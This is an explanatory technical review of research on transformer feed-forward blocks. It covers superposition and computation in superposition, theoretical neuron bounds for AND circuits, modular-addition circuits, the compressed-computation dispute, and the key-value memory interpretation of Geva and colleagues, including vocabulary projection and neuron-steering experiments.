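Ndubuaku and colleagues found that removing the feed-forward blocks from a 20-layer language model raised its loss by 0.47 nats (the natural-log unit of prediction error), but also removed 72% of its parameters. They then compared a 20-layer attention-only model with a 4-layer standard model of the same size, about 24 million parameters. In two of three pairs of runs, the standard model's loss was only about 0.006 nats lower. In the third pair, the standard model became unstable late in training and finished with a higher loss than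 the attention-only model.

The attention-only model needed about twice as much computation per token, and at equal computation the standard design led by 0.26 nats. The near-tie also came from synthetic texts with a lot of worked reasoning. On educational web text, where the context contains the answer less often, the gap at equal parameters was 0.040 nats. None of the models had more than 87 million parameters, so the result may differ at the scale of current language models.

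## Theory and small networks: more detectors than neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated patterns. A layer is in superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. Superposition in a layer of neurons therefore implies polysemantic neurons.

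A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. If two neurons represent one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1), the first neuron responds to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so a linear readout can separate them perfectly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the feature directions rather than by what single neurons respond to.

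### Storing features is cheap

*Toy Models of Superposition* describes a small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually zero, it stored more than two, with some interference between them.

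Shi and colleagues discuss an even smaller case, with two features in one dimension. Suppose the features x₁ and x₂ are never negative and the network stores h = x₁ − x₂. If only one feature is active, ReLU(h) gives x₁ and ReLU(−h) gives x₂ without error. If both are active, at 0.9 and 0.5, the readouts are 0.4 and 0. As the features become sparser, they are active together less often, and the ReLU readout comes to explain nearly all of the variance, while the best linear readout never explains more than half.

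A high-dimensional space has room for many nearly perpendicular directions. When s features are active in a d-dimensional vector, a readout along one feature's direction picks up interference of about √(s/d) from the others, or 0.1 for 10 active features in 1,000 dimensions. If s stays fixed, the number of features the vector can represent at a given error grows exponentially with d.

A feed-forward block also has to compute new features, and each neuron applies only one nonlinear function. Computation in superposition means computing more nonlinear features than there are neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a small network trained to output the absolute value of each input. The obvious circuit uses two ReLU neurons per input, one for each sign, but the trained network shared neurons among inputs. Where a shared neuron raised the wrong output, another neuron pushed that output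 below zero, and a final ReLU set it to zero.

### Every pair of features

Hänni and colleagues study the task of computing the AND of every pair of F binary features, at most s of which are active at once. (The paper uses m for the number of features, but here m is still the number of neurons.) The single AND neuron from the previous section can be repeated to solve this task, but that takes one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

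Giving every AND of two features its own neuron takes too many neurons, even though the residual stream can be wide enough. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how wide a stored vector must be if every AND has its own threshold neuron. For a million features with 10 active, the leading terms of their formulas give between 1,400 and 2,600 dimensions, depending on how the thresholds are set and which kind of error has to vanish. Many current models have residual streams that wide, but a million features form about 500 billion pairs, and no model has that many neurons.

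Hänni and colleagues instead share neurons at random. Each neuron reads each feature with probability p, always with a weight of 1, and has a bias of −1. Its pre-activation is the number of active features among those it reads, minus 1, so it responds when at least two of them are active. No neuron detects any particular pair, but averaging the activations of all the neurons that read both features j and k gives a readout of the AND of j and k.

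If j and k are the only active features, all of these neurons have an activation of 1, so the average is exactly 1. Other active features cause interference by making these neurons respond when j and k aren't both active. If j is active and k isn't, a neuron responds if it also reads another active feature. If neither is active, it responds only if it reads two other active features, which is less likely. The table gives the expected readouts for p = 0.05.

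| Active features | Both j and k present | Only one present | Neither present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.36 |

With four active features, a threshold of 0.5 separates the cases easily. With 20, an input that contains only one of the two features gives an average of 0.95, almost the same as an input that contains both. The method therefore needs sparsity, because these averages depend on how many features are active at once and not on the total number of features.

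With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, each neuron reads about 50 features, so it contributes to the readouts of about 1,225 pairs, and each pair has about 25 neurons to average over. The one-per-pair circuit uses 50 times as many neurons. The table shows only averages, though. In a few pairs, many of the neurons will also read the same third feature, making the error much larger than 0.05.

The proof rules out unlucky pairs by using more neurons. It sets p to log²F/√m, so every pair keeps about log⁴F neurons regardless of m, while the chance that one of them also reads a given third feature falls as 1/√m. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many neurons.

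### What the theorems state

These bounds describe how the number of neurons grows when s is fixed and F is large. The symbol Õ leaves out constants and powers of log F, and ε is the largest error allowed in any readout.

| Result in Hänni and colleagues | What the network computes | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | All pairwise ANDs, with each feature on its own input coordinate | Õ(1/ε²) |
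| Theorem 2 | All pairwise ANDs, with the inputs in superposition | Õ(√F/ε²) |
| Theorem 8 | A Boolean circuit F gates wide, with depth up to any fixed power of F | Õ(F^(2/3)·s²) |

The paper's abstract gives F^(2/3) neurons for the pairwise ANDs with inputs in superposition, but Theorem 2 gives √F. The appendix repeats √F in the formal version of the theorem, and the exponent 2/3 appears in the theorems only for deep circuits. The two figures are compatible because F^(2/3) neurons can do any task that √F neurons can. For a million features, √F is 1,000 and F^(2/3) is 10,000, before including the hidden factors.

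Those hidden factors can be enormous. The proof of Theorem 1 uses log⁸F/ε² neurons, and Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸F is about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.1, the proof would need 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as using one neuron per pair. The theorem establishes that sharing takes fewer neurons once there are enough features, but it doesn't give a useful estimate for a network of realistic size.

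Deep circuits need extra neurons to correct errors that would otherwise build up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues alternate the AND layers with error-correction layers. These write each active feature as +1 or −1 on a random set of coordinates, then round every coordinate to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. A few ReLU neurons can compute this rounding as a staircase function, in which 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3) is one step. The rounding removes any noise smaller than 1/3. This version works for all but a negligible fraction of inputs, whereas Theorems 1 and 2 cover every sufficiently sparse input.

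### Random weights compute ANDs too

The weights can be random, because the previous section's result on random weights applies to all the pairwise ANDs. Hänni and colleagues prove this for a ReLU layer with Gaussian weights, no biases and about 1/ε² neurons, up to logarithmic factors.

The reason is easiest to see with weights from the standard normal distribution. For any two features, the neurons split into a group where the two features' weights have the same sign and a group where the signs differ. If only these two features are present, the weights in the first group reinforce each other and the average activation is 0.80. In the second group they partly cancel, and the average is 0.33. If only one feature is present, both groups average 0.40. Subtracting the second group's average from the first's and dividing by 0.47 therefore gives 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise.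 With 1,000 neurons, the typical error when one feature is present is about 0.08, no matter how many other features the layer could receive. Other active features add noise, as before.

A linear probe's success therefore doesn't show that a model computes a feature for a purpose. If a linear classifier can read "in French and about law" from a trained block's activations, another might be able to read it from an untrained block with the same inputs. Hänni and colleagues add that even a direction explaining 80% of a concept's variance may not be strong evidence that the model uses it. Researchers can control for this by running the same probe on a randomly initialized block, but to show that the model uses the feature, they have to change it and measure what happens downstream.

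The theorem doesn't imply that every probe will succeed on random activations, though. Its readout uses the sign of every weight, and a probe trained on a limited number of examples might not find that readout.

### A limit from counting

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask how large a network must be so that its weights can be set to compute any chosen list of ANDs. Their argument hardly depends on how neural networks work. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must have at least as many possible settings as there are lists.

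Specifying an ordered list of one million ANDs over 3,000 features takes about 22 million bits. If each weight holds 8 bits, the network needs at least 2.7 million weights, which would fill a square matrix with about 1,660 rows. In general, a list of A ANDs takes on the order of A log A bits, so a network with a fixed number of square layers and a fixed number of bits per weight needs at least on the order of √(A log A) neurons. Conversely, m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features from such a list.

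Most of the 22 million bits in the example specify only the order of the list. If any order will do, 3.4 million bits suffice and the matrix shrinks to about 660 rows. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their sharpest bounds depend on the order and may overstate what an unordered task needs.

The bound still holds for a network that is wrong on less than half of its inputs. It is also close to the best possible, because Adler and Shavit construct a network with on the order of √A·log A neurons and a constant number of layers that computes any such list without error when at most two inputs are active. If each input of an AND appears in at most A^(1/4) of the ANDs on the list (about 32 for a list of one million), the network connects both inputs to a random set of neurons assigned to that AND. Inputs that appear more often would make these sets interfere too much, so the network handles them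 with other techniques. Hänni and colleagues instead give each input its own set of neurons, which it uses for all its pairs. Allowing v active inputs in Adler and Shavit's network multiplies its size by about v·2ᵛ·log F. At v = 10, the first two factors alone come to 10,240.

The two papers' results are compatible because they cover different tasks. The lower bound applies to an architecture that has to be able to compute any list, and Shi and colleagues note that a particular function may have a much smaller implementation. Computing all the pairwise ANDs is one such function. F features have about F²/2 pairs, so applying the lower bound to this task would require more than F neurons, while Theorem 2 needs only about √F. A trained language model also computes one particular function, so the bound can't establish how many features its blocks compute. For any architecture that must handle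 arbitrary lists, the bound does rule out the exponential number that storage alone would allow.

### Modular addition: neurons that supply products

Some of the neurons that researchers understand best are in networks trained on simple arithmetic. In 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered small transformers trained on addition modulo P, where the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by P. According to *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026), they found that the network represents each input as a rotation on a circle and combines the rotations with trigonometric identities.

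A frequency w turns a into the angle α = 2πwa/P and b into β = 2πwb/P. Adding the numbers adds the angles, and wrapping around the circle takes care of the remainder. The network can store the sines and cosines of α and β in its embeddings, but to get from there to a + b it needs

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

The right side contains products, which no linear map can compute from the separate sines and cosines.

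ReLU neurons can build these products in more than one way. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) rewrites the formula using squares, much like the four-neuron multiplier in the previous section, and approximates each square with eight ReLU neurons to within 1/49. The full construction uses 36P neurons, or 3,492 for P = 97.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) has a more economical idea, in which no neuron computes a square. A neuron's input weights are waves, so that its pre-activation is cos(α + φ₁) + cos(β + φ₂), with random phases φ₁ and φ₂. Its output weight for each possible answer c is cos(2πwc/P + φ₁ + φ₂). A single neuron's contribution is messy, but averaging over the random phases removes everything except a multiple of

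cos(2πw(c − a − b)/P)

which is largest when c is the right answer. The multiple is 4/(3π²), or about 0.135. With enough neurons the network's prediction is therefore almost certain to be correct. Using several frequencies helps, because with only one the runner-up is very close: for P = 97, its cosine is 0.998 against 1 for the right answer.

Trained neurons look like this in some networks. *Assign and Add* (2026) plots the pre-activations of one second-layer neuron in a model trained on arithmetic, for every pair of operands, and they match the predicted wave of frequency 11 almost perfectly. This neuron is a detector in the sense of the first section, but the numbers that activate it come in evenly spaced bands and would look arbitrary to anyone who didn't suspect a wave. It also doesn't detect any particular sum, because that takes many neurons together.

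These networks are tiny, and every possible input can be listed. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) trains 256 ReLU neurons on 30% of the 9,409 possible pairs for P = 97. Even in this setting, clean waves aren't guaranteed. The *Counterexample* paper describes a network with a single neuron that doesn't settle on one frequency. It also notes that an earlier proof that clean waves emerge assumed at least 4(P − 1) neurons, or 384 for P = 97.

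### Codes in the weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, provide evidence on whether trained networks learn anything like the shared AND circuits. They trained a network with 16 binary inputs, 16 ReLU neurons and one output. The inputs were divided into eight pairs, and the output had to be 1 if both inputs in at least one pair were on. They trained the network on 30,000 examples and then looked mainly at the signs of the weights rather than their exact values.

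Among the neurons with positive output weights, the two inputs of a pair had nearly identical weights. The pair x₃ and x₁₁ had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, a set that Adler and colleagues call the pair's code. The pair x₉ and x₁₃ used neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. These neurons had negative biases, so each computed a soft AND, as in the constructions.

The codes overlap, so a single neuron is an unreliable detector. Neuron 4 responds to four different pairs, and also to x₃ and x₄ together, which belong to different pairs. But x₃ and x₄ share only two positive neurons, while the true pair x₃ and x₁₁ shares six, and neuron 3, which has a negative output weight, cancels much of the false signal. The formula could be recovered from the weights alone by matching each input with the one whose absolute weights correlated most closely with its own. This identified nearly every pair,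 provided the network had seen enough training data.

This network had 16 neurons for eight pairs, enough for one neuron per pair, but it still learned polysemantic neurons. Polysemantic neurons in a trained model therefore don't prove that it had too few neurons to give each feature its own. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codes because there are far more of them than non-overlapping ones, but this is a guess.

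The harder experiments tested whether the codes allow more features than neurons. The networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and the formulas contained between 2 and 64 four-way ANDs. Errors began when the number of ANDs reached roughly the number of neurons. At that point, each AND had on average fewer than about two neurons with positive weights on all four of its inputs, close to the most that would fit when half the weights are negative. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that these runs don't really achieve superposition, but report that networks trained on two-way ANDs could handle many more ANDs.

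Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks with a limited number of neurons on the all-pairs task and reported dense circuits instead of sparse ones. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, a post on the same task, also reports that the learned network differs from the sparse construction in key ways. The random-subset circuit is therefore one possible solution, but training may not find it.

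### The dispute over compressed computation

In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the other 50 has an average squared error of 1/12, or 0.083, per active input. The trained network did better, which looked like computation in superposition.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the network's design. The network stored its 100 inputs as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. These directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the stream added a little of every input to every other input's output. Training the network to correct for this is equivalent to training a plain block on the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where the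 matrix M contains the overlaps.

When Shi and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage vanished. A network trained with M and then fine-tuned without it immediately fell back to the 50-input solution. With random matrices in place of M, the error decreased as the entries grew, up to a typical size of about 0.03. The neurons' input and output weights also lay mostly in the 50 directions that M amplifies most. This is strong evidence that the gain came from fitting the linear term Mx and not from computing extra ReLUs. Weights built by hand from M reproduced the pattern but not the full improvement, so some of the mechanism remains unexplained. They also point out that the curves come from single runs.

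*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reached a more positive conclusion after removing the residual connection, which makes M zero, and training on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers, so the dispute is partly researchers correcting their own work.

An example with two outputs shows why the exponent matters. Errors of 0 and 1 have a mean square of 0.5, which is better than the 0.64 for two errors of 0.8. With fourth powers, the first pair still averages 0.5 but the second averages 0.41, so it becomes better to get every output partly wrong than to get half of them completely wrong and the rest right.

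With squared error, the network again learned 50 inputs and ignored the other 50. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of the 50-input solution. Every other exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried also spread the error evenly.

The mechanism is a sparse code in which each input has large positive weights, around 0.34, on five to seven neurons and small negative weights on the rest. Each neuron is shared by 10 to 12 inputs. Moving one input's activations onto another input's neurons always made the second input's output the strongest. A network rebuilt from three numbers and the pattern of large weights had a loss within 13% of the original's. The network returns only about 81% of the correct value, to limit interference between inputs. The code resembles the random codes of Hänni and colleagues,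 but it is for a continuous task and lacks their guarantees.

Another network learned a similar code without this change to the task. In the 2026 post *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson trained a one-layer ReLU network to identify which few items of a large vocabulary are present. The network gave each item a small group of neurons, much as a Bloom filter (a compact way to record which items belong to a set) gives each item a few bits. Gibson doesn't have a complete explanation of this network either.

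### From small networks to language models

In all these experiments the researchers chose the features, so they could count them and knew when each was active. Nobody has a full list of a language model's features, so nobody can check directly whether its blocks compute more features than they have neurons. That these features are sparse is also an assumption. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of a real network's features are sparse, and the interference table shows how quickly the shared circuits fail when features aren't sparse.

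In the compressed-computation experiments, the same 50 neurons learned either one input each or a shared code, depending on the exponent in the loss, so it is hard to extrapolate from one training setup to another. Language models train on a different loss, the log-probability of the next token. They also have many layers, and most recent ones use gated blocks. A gated neuron can multiply two readings directly, so it has less need for the indirect methods that ReLU networks use to compute products in modular addition.

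If language models have error-correction layers, changes to their activations should have almost no effect until the changes exceed some size. Hänni and colleagues cite Heimersheim and Mendel, who found such plateaus in GPT-2 small, but call this weak evidence because error correction is only one possible explanation.

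## The key-value memory study of 2021 and its follow-up

Without a list of a language model's features, researchers can start from its neurons and look for what makes each one respond. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) did this for 160 neurons in one model, and also examined which words the model's neurons make more likely. The paper came out at a conference in 2021, and people usually cite it by that year. Much of the later work on feed-forward blocks follows the paper in calling a reader a key, a writer a value, and the whole block a memory.

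### From stored sentences to stored weights

The terms come from networks that had a literal memory. In *End-To-End Memory Networks*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015) trained a network to answer questions about short stories. In one story, Sam picks up an apple in the kitchen, walks to the bedroom and drops it, and the question is where the apple is.

The network turns each sentence into two vectors, one for matching and one for content, and turns the question into one vector. It takes the dot product of the question vector with each matching vector, and softmax converts these scores into weights that add up to 1. The memory's output is the weighted sum of the content vectors. The network adds this output to the question vector and uses the new vector to search again, much as a transformer block adds its output to the residual stream. On questions that depend on two sentences, the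 error rate was 62% with one search and 15.6% with two.

This memory holds the story, so a new story replaces everything in it. A feed-forward block's keys and values are weights, which stay the same for every text once training ends. Vaswani and colleagues connected the two ideas in an appendix to one version of the original transformer paper, pointing out that a feed-forward block has the same form as attention over learned parameters, with ReLU in place of softmax. They also replaced every feed-forward block in their translation model with attention over learned keys and values, keeping the parameter count the same. Two versions reached BLEU scores (a measure of translation quality) of 25.5 and 25.9, compared with 25.8 for the original model.

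Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, removed the feed-forward block from the transformer. They gave each attention layer a set of learned key-value pairs, called persistent vectors, which share one softmax with the keys computed from the text. On a benchmark of Wikipedia text, such a model with 114 million parameters scored 0.98 bits per character, the same as a 209-million-parameter transformer with feed-forward blocks. Without the persistent vectors, it performed poorly. Keeping a separate feed-forward block and only changing its ReLU to softmax also performed worse than the merged layer.

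A learned key-value memory can therefore replace the feed-forward block. Geva and colleagues point out that this shows little about what the block does in an ordinary transformer, the question they set out to answer.

### Softmax and its unnormalized counterpart

If we leave out biases and write the keys as the columns of U and the values as the rows of D, the two formulas are

neural memory: softmax(xU)D

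feed-forward block: f(xU)D

where f is ReLU in the model from the 2021 study and GELU in many others. Normalization is the only difference, but it matters. The table applies softmax and ReLU to the pre-activations of the three-neuron block from the first section, then to two variations.

| Pre-activations | Softmax weights | ReLU activations |
|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, 1 | 0.705, 0.035, 0.259 | 2, 0, 1 |
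| −1, −4, −2 (each lowered by 3) | 0.705, 0.035, 0.259 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, −1, 1, 2 (a fourth neuron added) | 0.414, 0.021, 0.152, 0.414 | 2, 0, 1, 2 |

In a softmax memory, the weights always add up to 1, so lowering every score equally changes nothing, and adding a key that matches well takes weight from the others. The memory returns a weighted average of its values, dominated by the best matches. In a feed-forward block, each neuron's activation is computed independently of the others. With ReLU, the block can add nothing when no pattern is present, and it adds hundreds of value vectors when hundreds of patterns are present.

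### What activated the sampled neurons

The model was a 16-layer transformer that Baevski and Auli had trained on WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million words from Wikipedia. It has 247 million parameters, with d = 1,024 and m = 4,096, so its feed-forward blocks contain 65,536 neurons in total. Geva and colleagues picked ten neurons at random from each layer.

For each of these neurons, they ran the training text through the model one sentence at a time and recorded the neuron's activation at every word. The activation at a word depends only on that word and the ones before it, so each example is a prefix, the sentence up to that word. They kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. A graduate student in language processing then read these and noted any pattern in at least three of them. The student also labeled each pattern shallow (such as a shared last word) or semantic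 (such as a shared topic).

The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes, depending on the layer, fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16. One neuron in layer 1 responded to prefixes that ended in "substitutes". A neuron in layer 6 responded to prefixes that were about the military and ended in "base" or "bases", which is both a semantic and a shallow pattern. One in layer 16 responded to prefixes about television shows, even though the prefixes had no obvious words in common.

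A second experiment, which didn't rely on human judgment, supported the trend across layers. Geva and colleagues took 1,600 neurons and removed the first, the last or a random word from each neuron's top 50 prefixes. Removing the last word changed the activation most, but the effect was smaller in the upper layers. This fits the idea that neurons there depend less on the exact last word.

The paper prints all 25 prefixes for one neuron in layer 5. In 21 of them the last word is "press", so "detects the word *press*" is a good but incomplete description of the list. The word's meaning varies, from pressing a button to a wrestler's "Gorilla press" to talking to reporters. The annotator also recorded a semantic pattern, news and the media, which covers four prefixes, three of them among the 21. Three prefixes fit neither pattern. Two of those end in "switched", but a pattern had to appear in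 at least three prefixes to count.

The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron is hard to interpret for a similar reason. It could mean that most neurons are polysemantic, or that annotators often described the same pattern in several overlapping ways. Only one person annotated each neuron, so there is also no measure of how often two annotators would have agreed.

The top 25 prefixes are also a tiny fraction of the text a neuron responds to. The study found that between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons are active on a typical input, so an average neuron is active at roughly 10 to 50 million positions in the training text. Its description is based on only 25 of them. Most of the neuron's activations are moderate, and its behavior there could be quite different.

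The study also had no control for the readers. The vector at a position carries a lot of information about the current word, so even a random direction might collect prefixes with the same last word, and three matches out of 25 is a low threshold. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test on a newer model, Gemma-2-2B. One annotator judged 50 neurons from a middle layer, using ten texts for each, and found no clear pattern in 36. The two studies differ in model, block design and criteria, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but "every neuron has a pattern" shouldn't be treated as a general fact about language models.

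### From writers to words

A language model makes a prediction by multiplying the final stream vector by its output embedding matrix, which contains one vector per token. This gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Vocabulary projection applies the same multiplication to a single writer, as if it were the entire final vector.

For example, neuron 3 in the first section had the writer (−1, 1). Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with output embeddings (0, 2) for "tea", (1, 1) for "the" and (2, 0) for "run". The dot products are 2, 0 and −2, and softmax gives probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. These probabilities mean little because the neuron's activation will rescale the scores, but any positive activation keeps "tea" first and "run" last.

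The method assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer as it does at the output, an assumption Geva and colleagues call naive. A neuron in layer 2 might produce a vector that only layer 3 uses, in which case the words that vector ranks highest would be a coincidence.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tested whether each neuron's writer (its down-projection vector) matches its reader (its up-projection vector). For all 65,536 neurons, it compared the writer's top word with the word that actually followed the prefix that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose, reaching 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a word picked at random from the vocabulary. The actual next word also tended to rank higher in the writer's list in later layers.

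A rate of 3.5% is thousands of times better than chance, but it is only about 143 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. The comparison with chance also overstates the result, because some words are far more common than others and so come up often both as next words and, possibly, as the words that writers promote most. Shuffling the writers among the readers would have controlled for this. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) later applied this control with a different measure and confirmed that training matches writers to readers, though most writers point against their own readers.

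Geva and colleagues then looked at the 100 writers with the most confident projections, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of them, the writer's top word was the next word after at least one of the neuron's top 50 prefixes. One writer's top word was "part", which followed 92% of its neuron's top prefixes, as in "owing in large part". Another's was "jail", which followed only 4%, or two prefixes out of 50. The upper layers therefore contain neurons that recognize a context and promote the word that follows it, but these are a minority even among the neurons whose writers are most likely to show this behavior.

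### Hundreds of neurons at once

Geva and colleagues measured how many neurons contribute at once by running the model on 4,000 prefixes from text it hadn't trained on. In each layer, roughly 400 to 2,000 neurons were active at a time, far more than the one or few matching entries that the term "memory lookup" suggests. The number fell toward layer 10, around where semantic patterns became more common than shallow ones.

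They then projected each block's whole output onto the vocabulary and compared its top word with the top words of all 4,096 writers in the layer. In every layer, the block's top word matched no single writer's top word in at least about 68% of cases. This can happen when scores are added. If one writer gives three words the scores 3, 2 and 0, and another gives them 0, 2 and 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 3, so the second word wins although neither writer ranks it first.

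When the block's top word matched that of at least one neuron, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the prefix had fewer than five words in 43% of cases. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may store very common continuations, while other predictions need many neurons together. This is uncertain because a match doesn't show that the neuron caused the block's prediction.

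Geva and colleagues projected the residual stream vector at each layer and found that about a third of the model's final predictions already ranked first in the bottom few layers. The share rose quickly from layer 10. Most of the time, adding a block's output left the stream's top word in place, even when the block's own top word was different. When the top word did change, it usually became a third word that neither the stream nor the block had ranked first, and rarely the block's top word.

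They read through 100 such changes in the last layer. In 66 the new word was unrelated to the old one, such as "people" becoming "same", and in 34 it was related, such as "later" becoming "earlier". They guessed that blocks might work by ruling out the current top candidate so that another could take its place.

### The 2022 follow-up

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, tested this guess and mostly rejected it. They also changed the test for writers from whether a writer's top word was the right next word to whether its top 30 words had anything in common.

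They sampled ten writers per layer from the same Wikipedia model (160 in total) and from the 12-layer version of GPT-2 (120). Annotators looked for any concept shared by at least four of a writer's top 30 words. One GPT-2 writer's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another's consisted of relative pronouns. This time they included a control of random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real writers. The table gives the share of top words that fitted some concept. The last row excludes concepts that consisted only of punctuation or very common words.

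| Vector projected | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single writers | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole block outputs | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The control was necessary, since random vectors reached over 40% of the real writer vectors' score. In the Wikipedia model, however, the concepts found in random vectors were all names, not semantic or syntactic concepts, and names make up much of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, 24.9% of the real writer vectors' top words belonged to semantic concepts, compared with 4% for random vectors. The difference is convincing, though most of the top words in GPT-2 still fitted no concept. The annotators saw the words without context and took 8.5 minutes per vector, so they may have missed some concepts.

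Writers had recognizable concepts in all layers, including the lower ones, where the 2021 study had found almost no agreement with the next word. These results are compatible because a writer can favor a coherent group of words without any of them coming next, for example if later layers use the topic in some other way. The projection leaves out the normalization that GPT-2 applies to the stream. When Geva and colleagues normalized the writers first, the top-30 lists with and without normalization still overlapped by 64.5% on average, compared with about 0% for random vectors.

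The last row of the table shows that a block's output, which is the sum of thousands of readable vectors, is less readable than those vectors and scores below random ones. This is one reason to study neurons separately. It also means that this method can't describe the vector passed to later layers very well.

Geva and colleagues used the arithmetic of softmax to find out whether blocks promote words or rule them out. A neuron with activation a and writer w adds a(w·e) to the score of a word with output embedding e, which multiplies the word's unnormalized probability by exp(a(w·e)). In the three-word example, an activation of 0.841 adds 1.68 to the score of "tea" and nothing to the score of "the", so it multiplies the odds of "tea" against "the" by about 5.4.

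They looked at the ten neurons in each block with the largest contributions, measured as the size of the activation times the length of the neuron's down-projection vector. They recorded what these neurons added to a word's score when the block moved the model's eventual prediction permanently into first place, and when it pushed the leading word out of first place. The figures below are averages for a 24-layer GPT-2.

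| What happened to the word | Highest of the ten | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose to first place and stayed there | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| Lost first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

Words that rose in rank got a strongly positive score from at least one neuron. Words that fell got a mean score close to zero from the ten neurons, so on average the neurons weren't pushing them down, and other words apparently overtook them. In the last few layers, however, some neurons gave the leading word strongly negative scores. About 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons accounted for the most extreme scores.

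This evidence for promotion is weaker than it looks, because the ten dominant neurons typically supply only about 5% of the block's total contribution, by the same measure. Ten randomly chosen neurons gave rising words an average score of only 0.01, but if the other 4,086 neurons in the block each added that much, their total would be about 41, compared with 13 for the dominant ten. This estimate is very rough because the 0.01 is rounded. Also, adding the same number to every word's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score of zero isn't a natural dividing line between promoting a word and vetoing it.

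In GPT-2, neurons with negative activations sometimes appear among the ten largest contributors. Since GELU never goes below −0.17, these neurons must have long writer vectors, or the other contributions must be small. A negative activation reverses the writer's ranking of words, so the neuron suppresses the words at the top of its list.

The most direct evidence that the lists are meaningful comes from changing the activations. Geva and colleagues searched the 24-layer GPT-2 for writers whose top words included "safe", "thank" or "peaceful", chose ten, and fixed those neurons' activations at 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though prediction got somewhat worse (perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3). Ten writers that an automatic toxicity filter had rated harmless lowered the share only to 52.7%, so the choice of words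 mattered. The experiment shows that these writers can push the output in the direction their top words suggest, but it doesn't show when the neurons do so on their own, because fixing their activations bypasses their readers.

### Memory as algebra and memory as storage

The formula for a feed-forward block can always be written with keys and values, whatever the weights are. An untrained block satisfies it too. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, give an even more striking example of how little such an identity proves. Each step of gradient descent adds to a linear layer's weight matrix W the product of an error signal eₜ and the input xₜ at that step. After T steps, the layer's output for a new input x is

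Wx = W₀x + (x₁·x)e₁ + (x₂·x)e₂ + … + (x_T·x)e_T

where W₀ is the matrix before training. Any linear layer trained this way is therefore exactly a key-value memory, with every training input as a key. In this sense nothing is ever lost, but that doesn't help the network much. Irie and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. Every digit was still in the sum, but the clothing entries interfered with them.

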